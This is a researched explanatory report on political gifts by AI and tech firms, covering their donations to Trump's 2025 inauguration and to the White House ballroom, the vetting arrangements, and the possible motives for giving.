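# Corporate gifts and sponsorships to political institutions by AI firms

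## What gifts to political institutions are and why AI firms give them

Corporate gifts to political institutions are money, goods or services that companies give to public bodies, or to projects and nonprofits that those bodies control or favour. Companies pay for inaugural balls, sponsor receptions and national celebrations, contribute to public buildings and presidential libraries, and supply software or staff without charge. In 1999, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, General Motors, Coca-Cola and other corporations helped pay for renovations to the US vice president's residence, and critics accused them of investing in access. Companies that build and supply artificial intelligence have become prominent givers more recently. They give to governments that decide which chips they may export, which laws apply to their models and whose software the army buys. The record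 is fullest for the United States since January 2025, when Donald Trump's second term began.

In this report, an institutional gift is one made to an institution or its project rather than to an official personally. The 24-karat gold plaque that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, handed Trump during a White House visit was a personal gift. An in-kind gift consists of goods, software, services or staff time instead of cash. For example, Amazon gave the 2025 inauguration $1 million in cash and counted its streaming of the ceremony as another $1 million in kind. A sponsorship is a payment towards an event or organisation in return for stated benefits such as a logo, a speaking slot or invitations.

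Lobbying differs from a gift because the company pays its own staff or hired advocates to argue its case, and the institution receives nothing. Campaign money goes to candidates, parties and political action committees (PACs), which collect and spend money on elections. The law treats campaign money and gifts differently. A federal contractor may not give to any federal political committee, even a "super PAC" that can otherwise raise unlimited sums, as the campaign-finance specialist Craig Holman confirmed to the newsletter writer Molly White. The contractor can, however, give money to a nonprofit that is building something for the president. The Wall Street Journal, in a July 2026 investigation that Common Dreams quotes at length, found no law that stops presidents from raising unlimited sums for such nonprofits, though bribery law still forbids trading a gift for an official act.

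### The firms and what they want from government

"AI firms" covers developers of large models (OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic), cloud companies that rent out computing power (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle), chipmakers (Nvidia, AMD) and data contractors such as Palantir, whose software lets agencies combine and search their records. Several companies fit more than one category, and the firms' interests differ a good deal.

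Nvidia wants licences to export advanced chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for looser limits, and the company eventually won permission to sell some of these chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Palantir relies on government contracts, including one with the Army worth $10 billion. The cloud companies also sell to the government. Public Citizen's *BALLROOM BILLIONS*, an analysis of federal spending data up to late May 2026, credits Microsoft with $318.7 million in new or expanded contracts since demolition began for Trump's White House ballroom, and Amazon with $255.7 million, which are small sums for companies of their size. Both also face antitrust matters, as do Apple, Meta and Nvidia, according to Public Citizen's *Banquet of Greed*.

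Meta's federal contracts over five years came to only $49,599, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Apple and Meta Donated Millions to Trump's Ballroom*, so whatever it hopes for from Washington must lie in regulation and enforcement. One such goal is preemption, the federal override of state AI laws. Meta, Google and OpenAI all lobbied the White House for it before Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty different sets of regulation.

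These aims differ in who benefits. An export licence, a contract or a merger approval goes to one company. Preemption helps every model developer, including those that gave nothing, so a single firm has less reason to pay for it alone. An exchange of a gift for a decision is easier to imagine and to look for when the decision concerns one firm.

### How much they give

The most commonly cited figure on this subject is $653 million, from *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, a 2026 report by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group openly hostile to the practice. The figure covers what technology companies, their executives and some of their investors spent "to win favor with Trump and Republicans", and most of that spending was not gifts to institutions.

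| Part of the tally | Amount | Recipient | Institutional gift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election spending, 2024 and 2026 cycles | about $545 million | Super PACs and other campaign groups | No |
| Inauguration | about $35 million | Inaugural committee | Yes |
| Google and Meta lawsuit settlements | $44 million | White House ballroom and Trump's presidential library | Yes, with reservations |
| Amazon's payment for a documentary | at least $28 million | Melania Trump | No |
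| Microsoft's sponsorship of "USA House" at Davos | up to $1 million | A venue for Trump's visit to the World Economic Forum | Yes |

Public Citizen groups the last three rows as $73 million of other gifts. Excluding the documentary, which paid a person rather than an institution, and including the inauguration brings gifts to institutions to about $80 million, or 12% of the headline figure. The settlements are harder to count as gifts because the companies that paid them also ended a lawsuit. Without the settlements, the total falls to about $36 million.

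The headline total is also a poor guide to spending by AI firms. Elon Musk and his companies, together with the ByteDance investor Jeffrey Yass and his wife, account for $477 million of the election spending, or seven-eighths of it. The total also depends heavily on what is counted. *Robo-Trump*, another Public Citizen tally, counted more than $1 billion in "influence spending", including $764.5 million from tech executives and investors, about a quarter of which did not favour Republicans.

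Public Citizen's tally, by contrast, understates institutional gifts. It omits most ballroom donations, for which Public Citizen had no amounts, and the $10 million that Musk's company X paid towards the presidential library to settle a suit. *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), a statement by Tech Oversight Project, another critic of the industry, puts the technology industry's ballroom commitments at more than $126 million, based on a donor list that The Washington Post published in October 2026. Those commitments alone exceed all the institutional gifts in Public Citizen's tally.

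Counting firms instead of dollars avoids some of this trouble. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group and also a critic, tracked hundreds of donations to ten funds and projects that Trump favours. In CREW's *Fifteen companies have contributed to at least three of Trump’s pet projects*, Meta gave to the most, with six. Amazon, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase each gave to four, and Nvidia and Palantir are among the eleven that gave to three. Five of the fifteen are therefore AI firms in the sense used above. The others include arms makers, a tobacco company, an oil company and a maker of lawn products.

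CREW's count is broad in places. It includes pledges, lawsuit settlements, and contributions to Trump's main super PAC and to "Trump Accounts", which are tax-deferred savings accounts for children. A company was counted for Trump Accounts if it paid into accounts for its own employees' children, which looks more like a staff benefit than a gift to the state. Still, a firm that contributed to the ballroom fund, the inauguration and the White House Easter events is evidently not just supporting one cause it likes.

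### From giver to decision

A gift of this kind goes from the giver to the recipient, often through an intermediary, which is a nonprofit or committee that receives the gift and passes it to a political institution or spends it on the institution's behalf. The giver then gets some benefit in return, and the gift may also affect a government decision.

Nvidia helped fund the White House ballroom by donating through a nonprofit, the Trust for the National Mall. The donations are tax-deductible for the donors. A budget official told Fortune (2026) that the money then went into a National Park Service gift account. The White House gets the building. CBS News reported that the president hosted a dinner in October 2025 to thank donors. The dinner is an example of access, a common benefit of such gifts, which means meetings, invitations and contact with decision-makers that others do not get. For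 Nvidia, the government decision that may be at stake is permission to sell chips to China.

Outsiders can sometimes document the early part of this path from filings, leaks and guest lists. The last step is much harder to document because it requires estimating what the government would have done without the gift. Firms with more at stake are more likely both to give and to be the subject of large decisions, some of them favourable. This selection effect can make gifts seem to have influenced decisions when they did not. CREW found that all fifteen repeat donors had business before the government or wanted something from Trump, but the same is true of nearly all large companies. A useful comparison would be how often similar firms that gave nothing got the same favourable outcome.

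### Why firms give

There are four main explanations for why AI firms give to political institutions. They overlap, and one company may have several motives at once, but they lead to different expectations about who gives, when and how much.

The most serious allegation is quid pro quo, in which a firm gives something of value in return for a specific official decision. If so, gifts should come from firms with a decision pending, be made close to the time of that decision, and be larger when the decision is worth more. Some reporting suggests that such exchanges occur. In *The Trump Transaction Tax* (2026), DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relays the Journal's findings that at dinners costing $1 million a head, Trump's fundraiser Meredith O'Rourke reportedly writes down what the president promises donors and passes the notes to White House officials. At least one such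 dinner, which Huang attended, raised money for a super PAC, so this is mainly evidence about campaign money and applies to institutional gifts only by extension.

The amounts fit less well with the idea that firms give in exchange for particular decisions. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Altman and Cook each gave the inauguration $1 million, although what they wanted from government was worth very different sums to them. Ballroom gifts cluster at $25 million, $10 million and $5 million. Prices negotiated for particular decisions would vary more. The timing sometimes fits poorly too. According to Tech Oversight Project, Nvidia made its ballroom gift nearly three months after its China deal with Trump. A late gift could still be a reward, or an advance payment for the next licence, but it cannot have caused the earlier decision unless someone had promised it beforehand.

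Flat prices look more like an entrance fee, as one would expect if firms are buying access. If so, donors get meetings whatever they want to discuss, and whether or not they then persuade the officials they meet. Several chief executives and board members told the Journal that they believe contributions and access to Trump are linked, and when a company's problem reaches the president, he reportedly asks how much it has given. CREW found that executives from thirteen of its fifteen repeat donors had met Trump or joined him on trips or at events. This does not by itself show that donations bought access, because the heads of Amazon and Lockheed Martin would meet any president, and CREW gives no comparable figure for large companies that did not donate.

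The candid remarks best fit the protection account, in which a firm gives to avoid punishment. On this account, the most likely givers are companies that have had bad relations with officials and are heavily exposed to their discretion. They give more readily once their rivals have, and the gift succeeds if nothing happens to them. Michigan Public (2024) described the tech industry's courtship of Trump after the election as partly an attempt to avoid a repeat of his first term, when he attacked Jeff Bezos's Washington Post and the Pentagon awarded a $10 billion contract to Microsoft over Amazon. Amazon later accused Trump of using the military budget for a personal agenda. DeHaven calls a contribution made under such conditions "a rational business precaution".

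A firm may also give because it was asked. According to the Journal, Trump asks O'Rourke which companies have paid and which have not, gives her the names of people he has recently met, and raises the amounts she was planning to request, sometimes to $50 million. A firm that receives such a request must either pay or be known to have refused. The best-known case of an AI firm in disfavour shows that the government can hurt an AI company, but not that it hurts companies for not giving. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Public Citizen calls this retaliation, but even if it is, the dispute was over contract terms.

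CREW quotes executives at two companies, neither of them an AI firm, on why companies make these gifts. In Axios' *Coinbase explains donation to Trump's ballroom* (2025), an interviewer asked Coinbase's president, Emilie Choi, whether the gift was meant "to keep good relations with the White House", and Choi replied "sure". Her one-word assent to the interviewer's phrase is compatible with seeking access, protection or ordinary goodwill. Anzio Williams, an executive in NBCUniversal's local stations division, said more bluntly that naming a theme-park ride after Trump would be fine "as long as it means they leave us alone". Raw Story's *NBC journalists seethe as exec reportedly floats a Universal ride* bases that quotation on accounts from attendees at a training day for journalists, where Williams was defending a gift by the parent company, Comcast. The article does not suggest that Williams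 had decided on the gift.

AI firms attribute their gifts to goodwill. Nvidia said it was proud to give to a nonpartisan trust and that its support for the United States was "independent of any business interests" (Sunil, 2026, *Nvidia, Apple each donated $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom*). Altman presented his inaugural gift as support for keeping America ahead in AI. Bezos, after meeting Trump before the inauguration, spoke of reducing regulation and said, "if I can help him do that, I'm going to help him". He was agreeing with a policy, and there is no reason to assume he was insincere. Some giving in this period had a clear public purpose, such as Michael Dell's $6.25 billion for children's investment accounts, which Axios' *Trump invites America's wealthiest to fund his presidency* (2025) contrasts with money for the president's own circle.

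If goodwill were the main motive, the same firms should give on a similar scale under presidents of either party, and to projects no president cares about. A firm seeking goodwill from customers should also want publicity. Yet donors of at least $77 million to the ballroom asked for anonymity, and Tech Oversight Project lists Nvidia among them. Modesty could explain such a request, but the gifts were hidden only from the public, and the president was keeping track of who had paid. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, also does not seem to have given out of settled civic habit. Fortune (2024) reported that he declined to join other tech leaders in funding the inauguration. He later committed $1 million to the ballroom, anonymously, the day after Trump praised him at a business summit in Japan.

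## Donations to presidential inaugurations

Inaugural donations are the easiest of these gifts to check, because the organisers circulate a list of what donors receive at each donation level beforehand and must name their donors afterwards. The record of the 2025 inauguration shows which AI firms gave, how much and on what day, but almost nothing about how the organisers spent the money.

### How an inaugural committee works

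A president-elect appoints an inaugural committee, which uses donations to pay for events such as dinners and balls. Congress stages the swearing-in itself. The committee must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign-finance reports, within 15 days of its appointment. According to the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*, companies and unions may donate any amount. The ban on federal contractors donating to campaign committees does not cover inaugural committees, so Amazon and Microsoft, which are both contractors, could give directly.

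Foreign nationals may not donate to inaugurations, though American subsidiaries of foreign companies sometimes can. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025) has a note on safeguards for such gifts. The committee kept $500,000 from Shell USA but returned $500,000 to each of two American subsidiaries of Hanwha, a South Korean group, without stating a reason.

Congress banned foreign money and required inaugural committees to name their donors in its 2002 campaign-finance reform, and the FEC (2004) turned these requirements into detailed rules. A committee must file a report within 90 days after the ceremony, listing every donor whose gifts of money "or anything of value" total $200 or more, with an address, the date of each gift and a running total. Companies that employ registered lobbyists must also report their inaugural gifts under lobbying law, as the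 Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, notes.

The committee does not have to report how it spends the money, Deccan Herald noted. Most of what outsiders know about the 2017 committee's spending comes from its tax return. The Campaign Legal Center's *$26 Million Payment Shows Importance of Presidential Inaugural Committees Disclosing Their Donors* drew attention to $26 million paid to a newly created firm led by an associate of the Trump family. The same committee gave $5 million of the $107 million it had raised to charity.

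By custom, leftover money goes to charity. Managers of earlier inaugurations said they had mostly closed their books and begun donating within about three months, but Morris (2017) reported that Trump's first committee had donated nothing after nearly eight. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cites reports that Trump's allies intended most of the 2025 surplus, up to $30 million, for his presidential library rather than charity. If that estimate is right, the committee had spent or committed about $210 million, and no public filing itemises that sum.

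It is uncertain whether the transfer has happened. InfluenceWatch, an online encyclopedia of advocacy groups, states that it has but gives no amount, while CREW says only that leftover funds "may be donated" to the library. The destination affects disclosure because library funds do not have to publish how much they have raised. A company that employs lobbyists would have to disclose a direct gift to the library in its lobbying reports, but a company whose inaugural gift ended up there would have reported only a gift to the inauguration.

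### Who gave in 2025

In its first filing, in April 2025, Trump's inaugural committee reported raising $239 million, more than double the previous record of $107 million from 2017, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). An amended filing of 31 July put the total at $240.6 million, with $246.8 million accepted and $6.2 million returned. About 140 people and companies gave at least $1 million each.

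The amended filing lists these donors from the AI industry and its suppliers, in the order in which the committee received their money:

| Donor | Business | Amount | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3.ai | AI software for companies and agencies | $1,000,000 | 5 December 2024 |
| Sam Altman (personal) | Chief executive of OpenAI | $1,000,000 | 13 December |
| Perplexity | AI search | $1,000,000 | 13 December |
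| Broadcom | Chips | $1,000,000 | 16 December |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, retail | $1,000,000 | 23 December |
| Meta | Social media, AI models | $1,000,000 | 30 December |
| Tim Cook (personal) | Chief executive of Apple | $1,000,000 | 3 January 2025 |
| Google | Cloud computing, AI models | $1,000,000 | 6 January |
| Adobe | Design software | $1,000,000 | 6 January |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment | $1,000,000 | 6 January |
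| Micron | Memory chips | $1,000,000 | 8 January |
| Anthropic | AI models | $50,000 | 8 January |
| Scale AI | Training data | $125,000 | 10 January |
| Nvidia | AI chips | $1,000,000 | 13 January |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, software | $750,000 | 13 and 28 January |

These gifts total $12.9 million, just over 5% of what the committee kept. The inauguration did not depend on AI firms, though they were prominent donors. Oil companies, banks, drugmakers and cryptocurrency firms made gifts of similar size, and Chevron's $2 million was twice the largest gift in the table.

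The filing corrects several press accounts. Microsoft is often credited with $1 million, for instance in GZERO Media's *Graphic Truth*, but it gave $750,000, with $500,000 coming a week before the ceremony and $250,000 eight days after it. GZERO Media also names OpenAI as a corporate donor, but the filing lists Altman, not OpenAI, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO, Perplexity Give $1 Million to Trump’s Inaugural Fund* (2024) confirms that he used his own money. The distinction matters legally because a personal gift does not use company funds or need company approval, but it probably mattered less to the recipient, who knew which company Altman runs. The filing also has no entries for AMD, Oracle, Palantir or Elon Musk.

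Amazon valued its streaming of the ceremony at a further $1 million, but the committee's filing records only $1 million from Amazon in total and marks none of it as in-kind. The filing does list in-kind gifts from others, including $100,000 of lodging from Airbnb. The streaming may not have been a donation to the committee, since Congress runs the swearing-in and broadcasters can show it without giving the committee anything. If it was a donation, the committee should have listed it.

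### How 2025 differed from earlier inaugurations

Companies commonly gave to inaugurations before 2025. Microsoft gave $500,000 to Trump's in 2017 and the same amount to Joe Biden's in 2021. Google gave $285,000 to Trump's and $337,500 to Biden's. Quartz lists the chipmaker Qualcomm among the companies that gave $1 million to Biden's, the largest amount from any donor. Firms like these routinely gave to incoming presidents of either party, so a gift in 2025 needs no special explanation.

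Google's gift was about three times its previous one, and Microsoft's was 50% larger. The increase was sharpest at Amazon, which had given about $58,000 in 2017, and at Meta, which had given nothing to either previous inauguration. Both had a difficult history with Trump. Amazon had been in a dispute over the Pentagon contract, and Meta had suspended his accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The pattern is more consistent with companies seeking protection than with civic habit, but two companies are a small sample, and both also had far more at stake in federal AI policy than they had eight years earlier.

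Some earlier presidents voluntarily limited donations. George W. Bush capped them at $250,000 for his second inauguration in 2005. Barack Obama refused corporate money in 2009 and took no more than $50,000 from any individual, though he dropped the corporate ban four years later. Biden accepted up to $1 million from a company and $500,000 from a person. These limits did not bind later presidents, and Chevron's gift in 2025 exceeded Biden's corporate limit.

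Trump's 2025 inaugural committee raised more than twice as much as his 2017 committee. The 2017 total is a fairer comparison than Biden's in 2021, since the president, the type of event and the legal rules were the same. The $61.8 million that Biden's committee raised is a poor baseline because the pandemic had removed most of the dinners and balls that donors usually attend, so the committee had fewer expenses and less to offer donors.

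Companies were also more open about giving. Many had tried to keep their distance from Trump in 2017, GZERO Media notes, but this time they announced their gifts long before the filing was due. A month before the ceremony, Fortune (2024) published a preliminary list of donors that included Meta, Amazon, Altman and Perplexity. Deccan Herald attributes this openness partly to a wish to be seen backing Trump's return. Since the law required the names to be disclosed anyway, companies lost little by announcing early, and the president-elect could see who had come forward first. Early announcements may also have put pressure on firms that had not yet given.

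### What donors received

The committee offered donors packages in tiers. The Hill's *Trump team outlines inauguration benefits for donors* reports that the top tier, for people who gave $1 million or raised $2 million from others, came with six tickets to events between 18 and 20 January. These events included a reception with Trump's Cabinet picks and a dinner with Vice President-elect JD Vance and his wife. According to Salon (2025), a "candlelight dinner" with Trump was among the most sought-after events. The lowest tier began at $50,000, and Public Citizen reports that donors who gave less got no special access.

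The package prices explain many of the amounts in the table above. Twelve of the fifteen donors gave exactly what the top package cost, and Anthropic gave the minimum for the bottom one. Paying the asking price is consistent with buying access, but also with just wanting to be counted among the top donors.

According to Salon, the price of access doubled from $500,000 in 2017, when that amount bought a dinner with Trump and Mike Pence. In its brochure, the 58th Presidential Inaugural Committee (2016) offered two tickets to a candlelight dinner to anyone who gave $250,000 or more, so the price rose fourfold if the two candlelight dinners were comparable. The Center for Public Integrity describes a 2017 package for larger donors that included four tickets to a dinner with the Pences and eight to a luncheon with "the ladies of the first families".

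Tickets cannot be the whole explanation, however, because they ran out. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 January that fundraisers had closed the packages and that some people were giving $1 million without expecting a seat or an invitation. The committee received Scale AI's money the next day, and Nvidia's donation and Microsoft's first payment on 13 January. These dates are not conclusive, since a firm may pledge and reserve its places weeks before it pays. Microsoft made its second payment after the events had ended. If any of these firms gave after the packages had closed, it was paying to be on the donor list, which fits seeking protection or general goodwill better than buying a place at a dinner.

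The most visible benefit was a seat at the swearing-in. KVIA reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had prime seats. But Musk, who had spent more than anyone else on Trump's election, sat close by without having given the committee anything. The committee also did not fully control these seats. In its brochure, the 2017 committee had warned donors that the congressional ceremony was "not part of our official package", though it would have some tickets. A good seat therefore shows that a person was in favour, but the donation may have been only a small part of the reason.

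The same caution applies to donors who obtained government posts. KVIA names several, including Linda McMahon, the education secretary, who gave $1 million, and Jared Isaacman, then Trump's choice to lead NASA, who gave $2 million. McMahon's gift reached the committee on 10 December, three weeks after Trump had announced her nomination, so it is weak evidence that she bought the post.

When their gifts became public, two of the AI donors gave reasons that concerned Trump's coming term rather than the inauguration itself. Altman, who had previously given to Biden's re-election campaign, spoke of keeping America ahead in AI under Trump. Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, said the company wanted to "be a good partner to the administration", as Nover reported for GZERO Media.

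## Paying for the White House ballroom

The ballroom that Trump is building on the site of the White House's East Wing has drawn far more money from AI firms than his inauguration did. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Palantir, Amazon and Meta account for about $77 million of that money, while fifteen donors from the industry and its suppliers gave the inauguration $12.9 million. Unlike inaugural donors, ballroom donors could ask to stay anonymous, and the White House released a list of names in October 2025 without the amounts.

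Gifts pay for only part of the project. Trump told reporters on 31 March 2026 that it was "taxpayer-free". That month the contractor, Clark Construction, told the White House that the cost had risen to $600 million, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s Ballroom to Cost $600 Million, With Half Publicly Funded* (2026). A project summary listed $293 million of this as private funding and $307 million as public funding, mainly from the Secret Service and the White House Military Office. The White House says that donors will pay for the ballroom itself and that it is proper for the two agencies to provide security infrastructure.

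### The route from donor to White House

In October 2025, three parties signed the agreement that governs the gifts: the Executive Residence, the office that maintains the president's home; the National Park Service, part of the Interior Department; and the Trust for the National Mall, a nonprofit that raises money for the Park Service in central Washington. The public did not see the text for six months. Public Citizen requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in October, sued in December when the agencies had not answered, and received the 14 pages on 22 April 2026, according to the group's *Trump Administration Finally Discloses White House Ballroom Funding Contract*.

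Under the agreement, a gift such as Nvidia's $25 million starts with the Executive Residence, which identifies a potential donor, refers the donor to the Trust and tells the Trust whether the donor wants to remain anonymous. The office has fewer than 100 employees, including housekeepers, curators and calligraphers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration set to spend at least $900 million on White House* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation. The pledge form names Meredith O'Rourke, not the Executive Residence, as the main contact, Tech Oversight Project notes. CBS News' *Contract reveals fundraising deal for financing Trump's East Wing overhaul* established that potential donors had these forms by about 15 September 2025 and that the last party signed the agreement on 8 October. Fundraising had therefore begun more than three weeks before the agreement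 assigned that work.

The Trust then checks the donor and accepts the money. When it receives a written request, it transfers the money to a Park Service account, according to a letter to the Trust from House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2026). The Park Service passes it on to the Executive Residence, whose repair account normally gets $2.5 million a year from Congress. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by August 2026 the administration had directed $875 million to that account: $500 million from the Secret Service and the Military Office, $305 million from private donations and $70 million from a source not identified in the budget documents.

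Richard Leon, the federal judge hearing a lawsuit over the construction, called this arrangement a "Rube Goldberg contraption", after the cartoonist who drew needlessly complicated machines. Routing the money this way makes it hard to follow. A private nonprofit has the donors' names, and the building contracts are with an office exempt from the disclosure rules that cover most federal agencies. The Park Service, which sits between them, must answer public records requests, and the agreement became public through a request to the Park Service and its parent department.

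The Trust may keep a fee of 2.5% on the first $200 million in cash gifts and 2% on anything beyond that. The fee applies only to cash, or assets that can be turned into cash, that the Trust itself receives under the agreement. Donors had given $333 million by the end of September 2026. The permitted fee is about $7.7 million if all of that counts, or about $7.2 million if, for instance, Google's $22 million does not.

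The percentage is small, but it gives the Trust, which vets donors, a reason to approve them. The Trust could keep between $500,000 and $625,000 of Nvidia's gift, depending on whether the gift arrived before or after the first $200 million. The sums are also large for the Trust, which has worked with the Park Service for nearly 20 years. The Trust for the National Mall's *Response to January 13, 2026 Correspondence* (2026) puts its total investment in restoration projects and programmes at over $100 million, less than a third of what ballroom donors gave. None of this is evidence that the Trust approved a gift it should have refused. Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee have asked whether the Trust rejected any donors, and on what grounds.

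### Who checks the donors

Private donors helped create several national parks, and the Park Service has detailed rules for taking their money, set out in Director's Order 21 and a reference manual. For a single project, it normally uses a standard contract, which its *Instructions for the Use of a Philanthropic Support Agreement* describes as a way to document short-term or project-specific giving. In a second letter, to the Park Service's acting director, Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee compared the ballroom agreement with the usual rules. They are Trump's political opponents, but most of their points concern the wording of clauses.

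| Matter | Usual Park Service policy | Ballroom agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who vets gifts to a partner of up to $500,000 | The partner | The Trust |
| Who vets gifts to a partner above $500,000 | The Park Service, with approval by a senior official | The Trust, which consults the Park Service before accepting |
| Lawsuits the check covers | Mainly those involving the Interior Department | Those involving the Interior Department |
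| Business the check covers | Business with the Interior Department, including the Park Service | Business or permits with the Park Service |
| Anonymous gifts | Exempt from Park Service review | All parties must protect the donor's anonymity |
| Audit | A partner that raises $1 million or more in a year must have one and share it | No such clause |
| Feasibility study | Needed for projects of $1 million or more | None |
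| Alcohol and tobacco companies | Generally barred | Allowed |

The $500,000 threshold, at which Park Service staff would normally vet a gift themselves, matters most for AI firms because the average ballroom gift was about $5 million. The agreement instead makes the Trust responsible for vetting all gifts made through it "irrespective of amount". The Trust must consult the Park Service, but the agency no longer has a duty to run its own review.

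For gifts above a second threshold, $25,000, the Trust must make "reasonable efforts" to learn whether the donor is in a lawsuit involving the Interior Department, has or wants business with the Park Service or a permit from it, has lost the right to bid for federal contracts, has a recent history of civil or criminal violations, or is foreign. Companies giving millions are all subject to these checks.

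The focus on the Interior Department comes from the Park Service's ordinary policy, where it makes sense. If a company pays to restore a monument, the officials who benefit work for Interior, and a conflict arises mainly when the same officials are deciding the company's permit or fighting it in court. But the ballroom benefits the president, who has authority over every department. The House Democrats accept that a check limited to Interior may be enough in normal circumstances, but argue that this project needs a wider check because Trump is personally soliciting the money.

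The narrow check would miss the export licences Nvidia wants, because the Commerce Department handles them, not Interior. The Trust could have asked Nvidia every required question, received truthful answers and never learned that the company needed anything from the administration. The check would also miss Microsoft's antitrust matters and its new federal contracts, except any with the Park Service. The question about past violations is not limited to one department, but it covers only what a company has already done, not what it is waiting for.

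The usual policy might not have stopped these gifts either, because its specific questions are also limited to Interior. Its more general test is how a gift would look to a reasonable person who knows the relevant facts. A donor must not obtain special treatment or appear to, and the gift must not be likely to cause public controversy. A $25 million gift to a president's favourite project from a company that needs his approval for exports would have trouble passing. According to the manual, a gift from a party in litigation against the federal government, not just against Interior, may also look like an attempt to influence the case.

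The agreement does not clearly abolish this general test, since it tells the Trust to make sure gifts meet Park Service requirements. But it leaves that judgement to the Trust, a nonprofit that earns a fee on the gifts it accepts. A Park Service official would have faced a different pressure, because refusing a gift would have meant turning down money for a building the president wanted. The usual procedure might have led to few refusals, but it would probably have left more records at an agency that must answer records requests.

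A check on donors' business with the whole government would be hard to apply. About half of the ballroom money came from companies that held federal contracts during Trump's second term, or from their executives, so a strict ban on donors with federal business would have cost the project at least that share of its private funding. The Trust could instead ask donors about such business and publish their answers without refusing anyone. Democrats have proposed tighter limits in the Stop Ballroom Bribery Act.

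Anonymity weakens the checks further. The House Democrats warn that the White House may know who an anonymous donor is while deciding something the donor wants, and that the Trust, which has to do the vetting, may not know. The White House certainly knows, because its own office is supposed to find the donors. But the Democrats overstate the problem with the Trust, which may know too. The agreement requires it to keep donors' names private, which makes more sense if it has them, and the Democrats themselves asked the Trust whether it was told.

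They also see a loophole for foreign money. One clause bars foreign donors, and the next provides for anonymity "notwithstanding" that clause. The wording is careless, but a foreign gift would still breach the ban. The more realistic worry is that nobody outside the arrangement could detect such a gift.

The agreement also omits the usual section on the partner's own gift policy, although the Trust for the National Mall has one. Its *Gift Acceptance Policy Summary* states that all gifts "may be reviewed" for compliance with Director's Order 21, but does not guarantee a review. The agreement does not require the Trust to commission an audit, though the Democrats acknowledge that the Interior Department's inspector general can still examine the arrangement under existing law.

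### The donor list

In October 2026 The Washington Post published an internal fundraising spreadsheet it had obtained confidentially. *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the spreadsheet gives the source, date and amount of 67 donations of $10,000 or more, received by the end of September and totalling $333 million. At least $77 million came from donors who had asked for anonymity. Before the Post published the spreadsheet, the public had only the White House's list of 37 names. *Meet all 37 White House ballroom donors funding the $400 million build* (Paoli, 2026) covers each donor on that list.

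The table sets the largest technology gifts beside what the same companies, or their chief executives, gave the inauguration.

| Donor | Ballroom | 2025 inauguration | Named by the White House in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $25 million | $1 million | No |
| Apple | $25 million | $1 million from Tim Cook personally | Yes |
| Google | $22 million, from a lawsuit settlement | $1 million | Yes |
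| Microsoft | $10 million | $750,000 | Yes |
| Palantir | $10 million | None listed | Yes |
| Amazon | $5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Meta | $5 million | $1 million | Yes |

Nvidia, Apple, the Adelson family and Charles Ergen, co-founder of the satellite television company Dish Network, each gave $25 million, the most of any donor. Google's money came from its settlement of Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his YouTube account.

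Nvidia gave 25 times as much to the ballroom as it had to the inauguration, Microsoft about 13 times as much, and Amazon and Meta five times as much. The four companies had given roughly the same amount to the inauguration, but their ballroom gifts differ by up to a factor of five. Nvidia, with one very valuable permission at stake, gave the most of the AI firms, as one would expect if firms pay according to what they want. Amazon fits this explanation less well, because it also has much at stake but gave half as much as Palantir, a far smaller company.

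Tech Oversight Project put the technology industry's gifts at more than $126 million, about 38% of the total and more than any other industry gave. The group presented this figure as one of the Post's findings and did not explain who had added it up or which donors counted as technology. The individual gifts it mentions make the figure plausible. The seven in the table come to $102 million. Cisco and ServiceNow gave $5 million each, and Salesforce and Marc Benioff committed $3 million together, bringing the sum to $115 million. The remaining $11 million or so would have to come from technology donors the group did not name.

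That share includes Apple and the business-software companies, so it overstates what AI firms gave. The six AI firms in the table gave $77 million, or 23% of the total. (Anonymous donors happened to give the same amount.) Without Google's settlement, the six firms' figure falls to $55 million, or 17%. Tech Oversight Project's director also named OpenAI among the companies that Congress should investigate, but the group stated no amount for any OpenAI gift.

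The spreadsheet covers only money received by the end of September, whereas Tech Oversight Project describes several of the same gifts as commitments, which can be made long before they are paid. It also omits gifts under $10,000. Trump is not listed, although he said in 2025 that he and some friends were paying for the whole ballroom.

### What the recipients and donors say

The Trust for the National Mall describes its role as administrative. In its first letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Trust (2025) called itself a nonpartisan partner that serves the Park Service's priorities. It has also said that it neither solicits ballroom donations nor has any role in designing or building the ballroom. The agreement supports the Trust's account of who solicits donations, but it also makes the Trust responsible for deciding whether a donor is acceptable, which goes beyond handling money.

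A spokesperson told CBS News that the Trust publishes donors' names in its annual report, on its website and in tax filings, but respects requests for anonymity. When House Democrats asked for a meeting about the donations in October 2025, the Trust refused, citing a section of the tax code that exempts donors' names from public inspection. The House Natural Resources Committee Democrats replied that the section does not prevent a nonprofit from giving information to Congress. They appear to be right about its scope, but their August letter requested a briefing and was not a subpoena.

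White House spokesman Davis Ingle rejected criticism over conflicts of interest after the Post published the list. He had earlier told the Post that $400 million in private donations would pay for the ballroom itself, and Trump has said that the project is fully financed. The donations on the list fall $67 million short of the $400 million. Pledges still unpaid at the end of September could fill the gap, as could Trump's own contribution if he makes one. The White House did not answer the Post's questions about the source of all the money or the total cost of the planned work.

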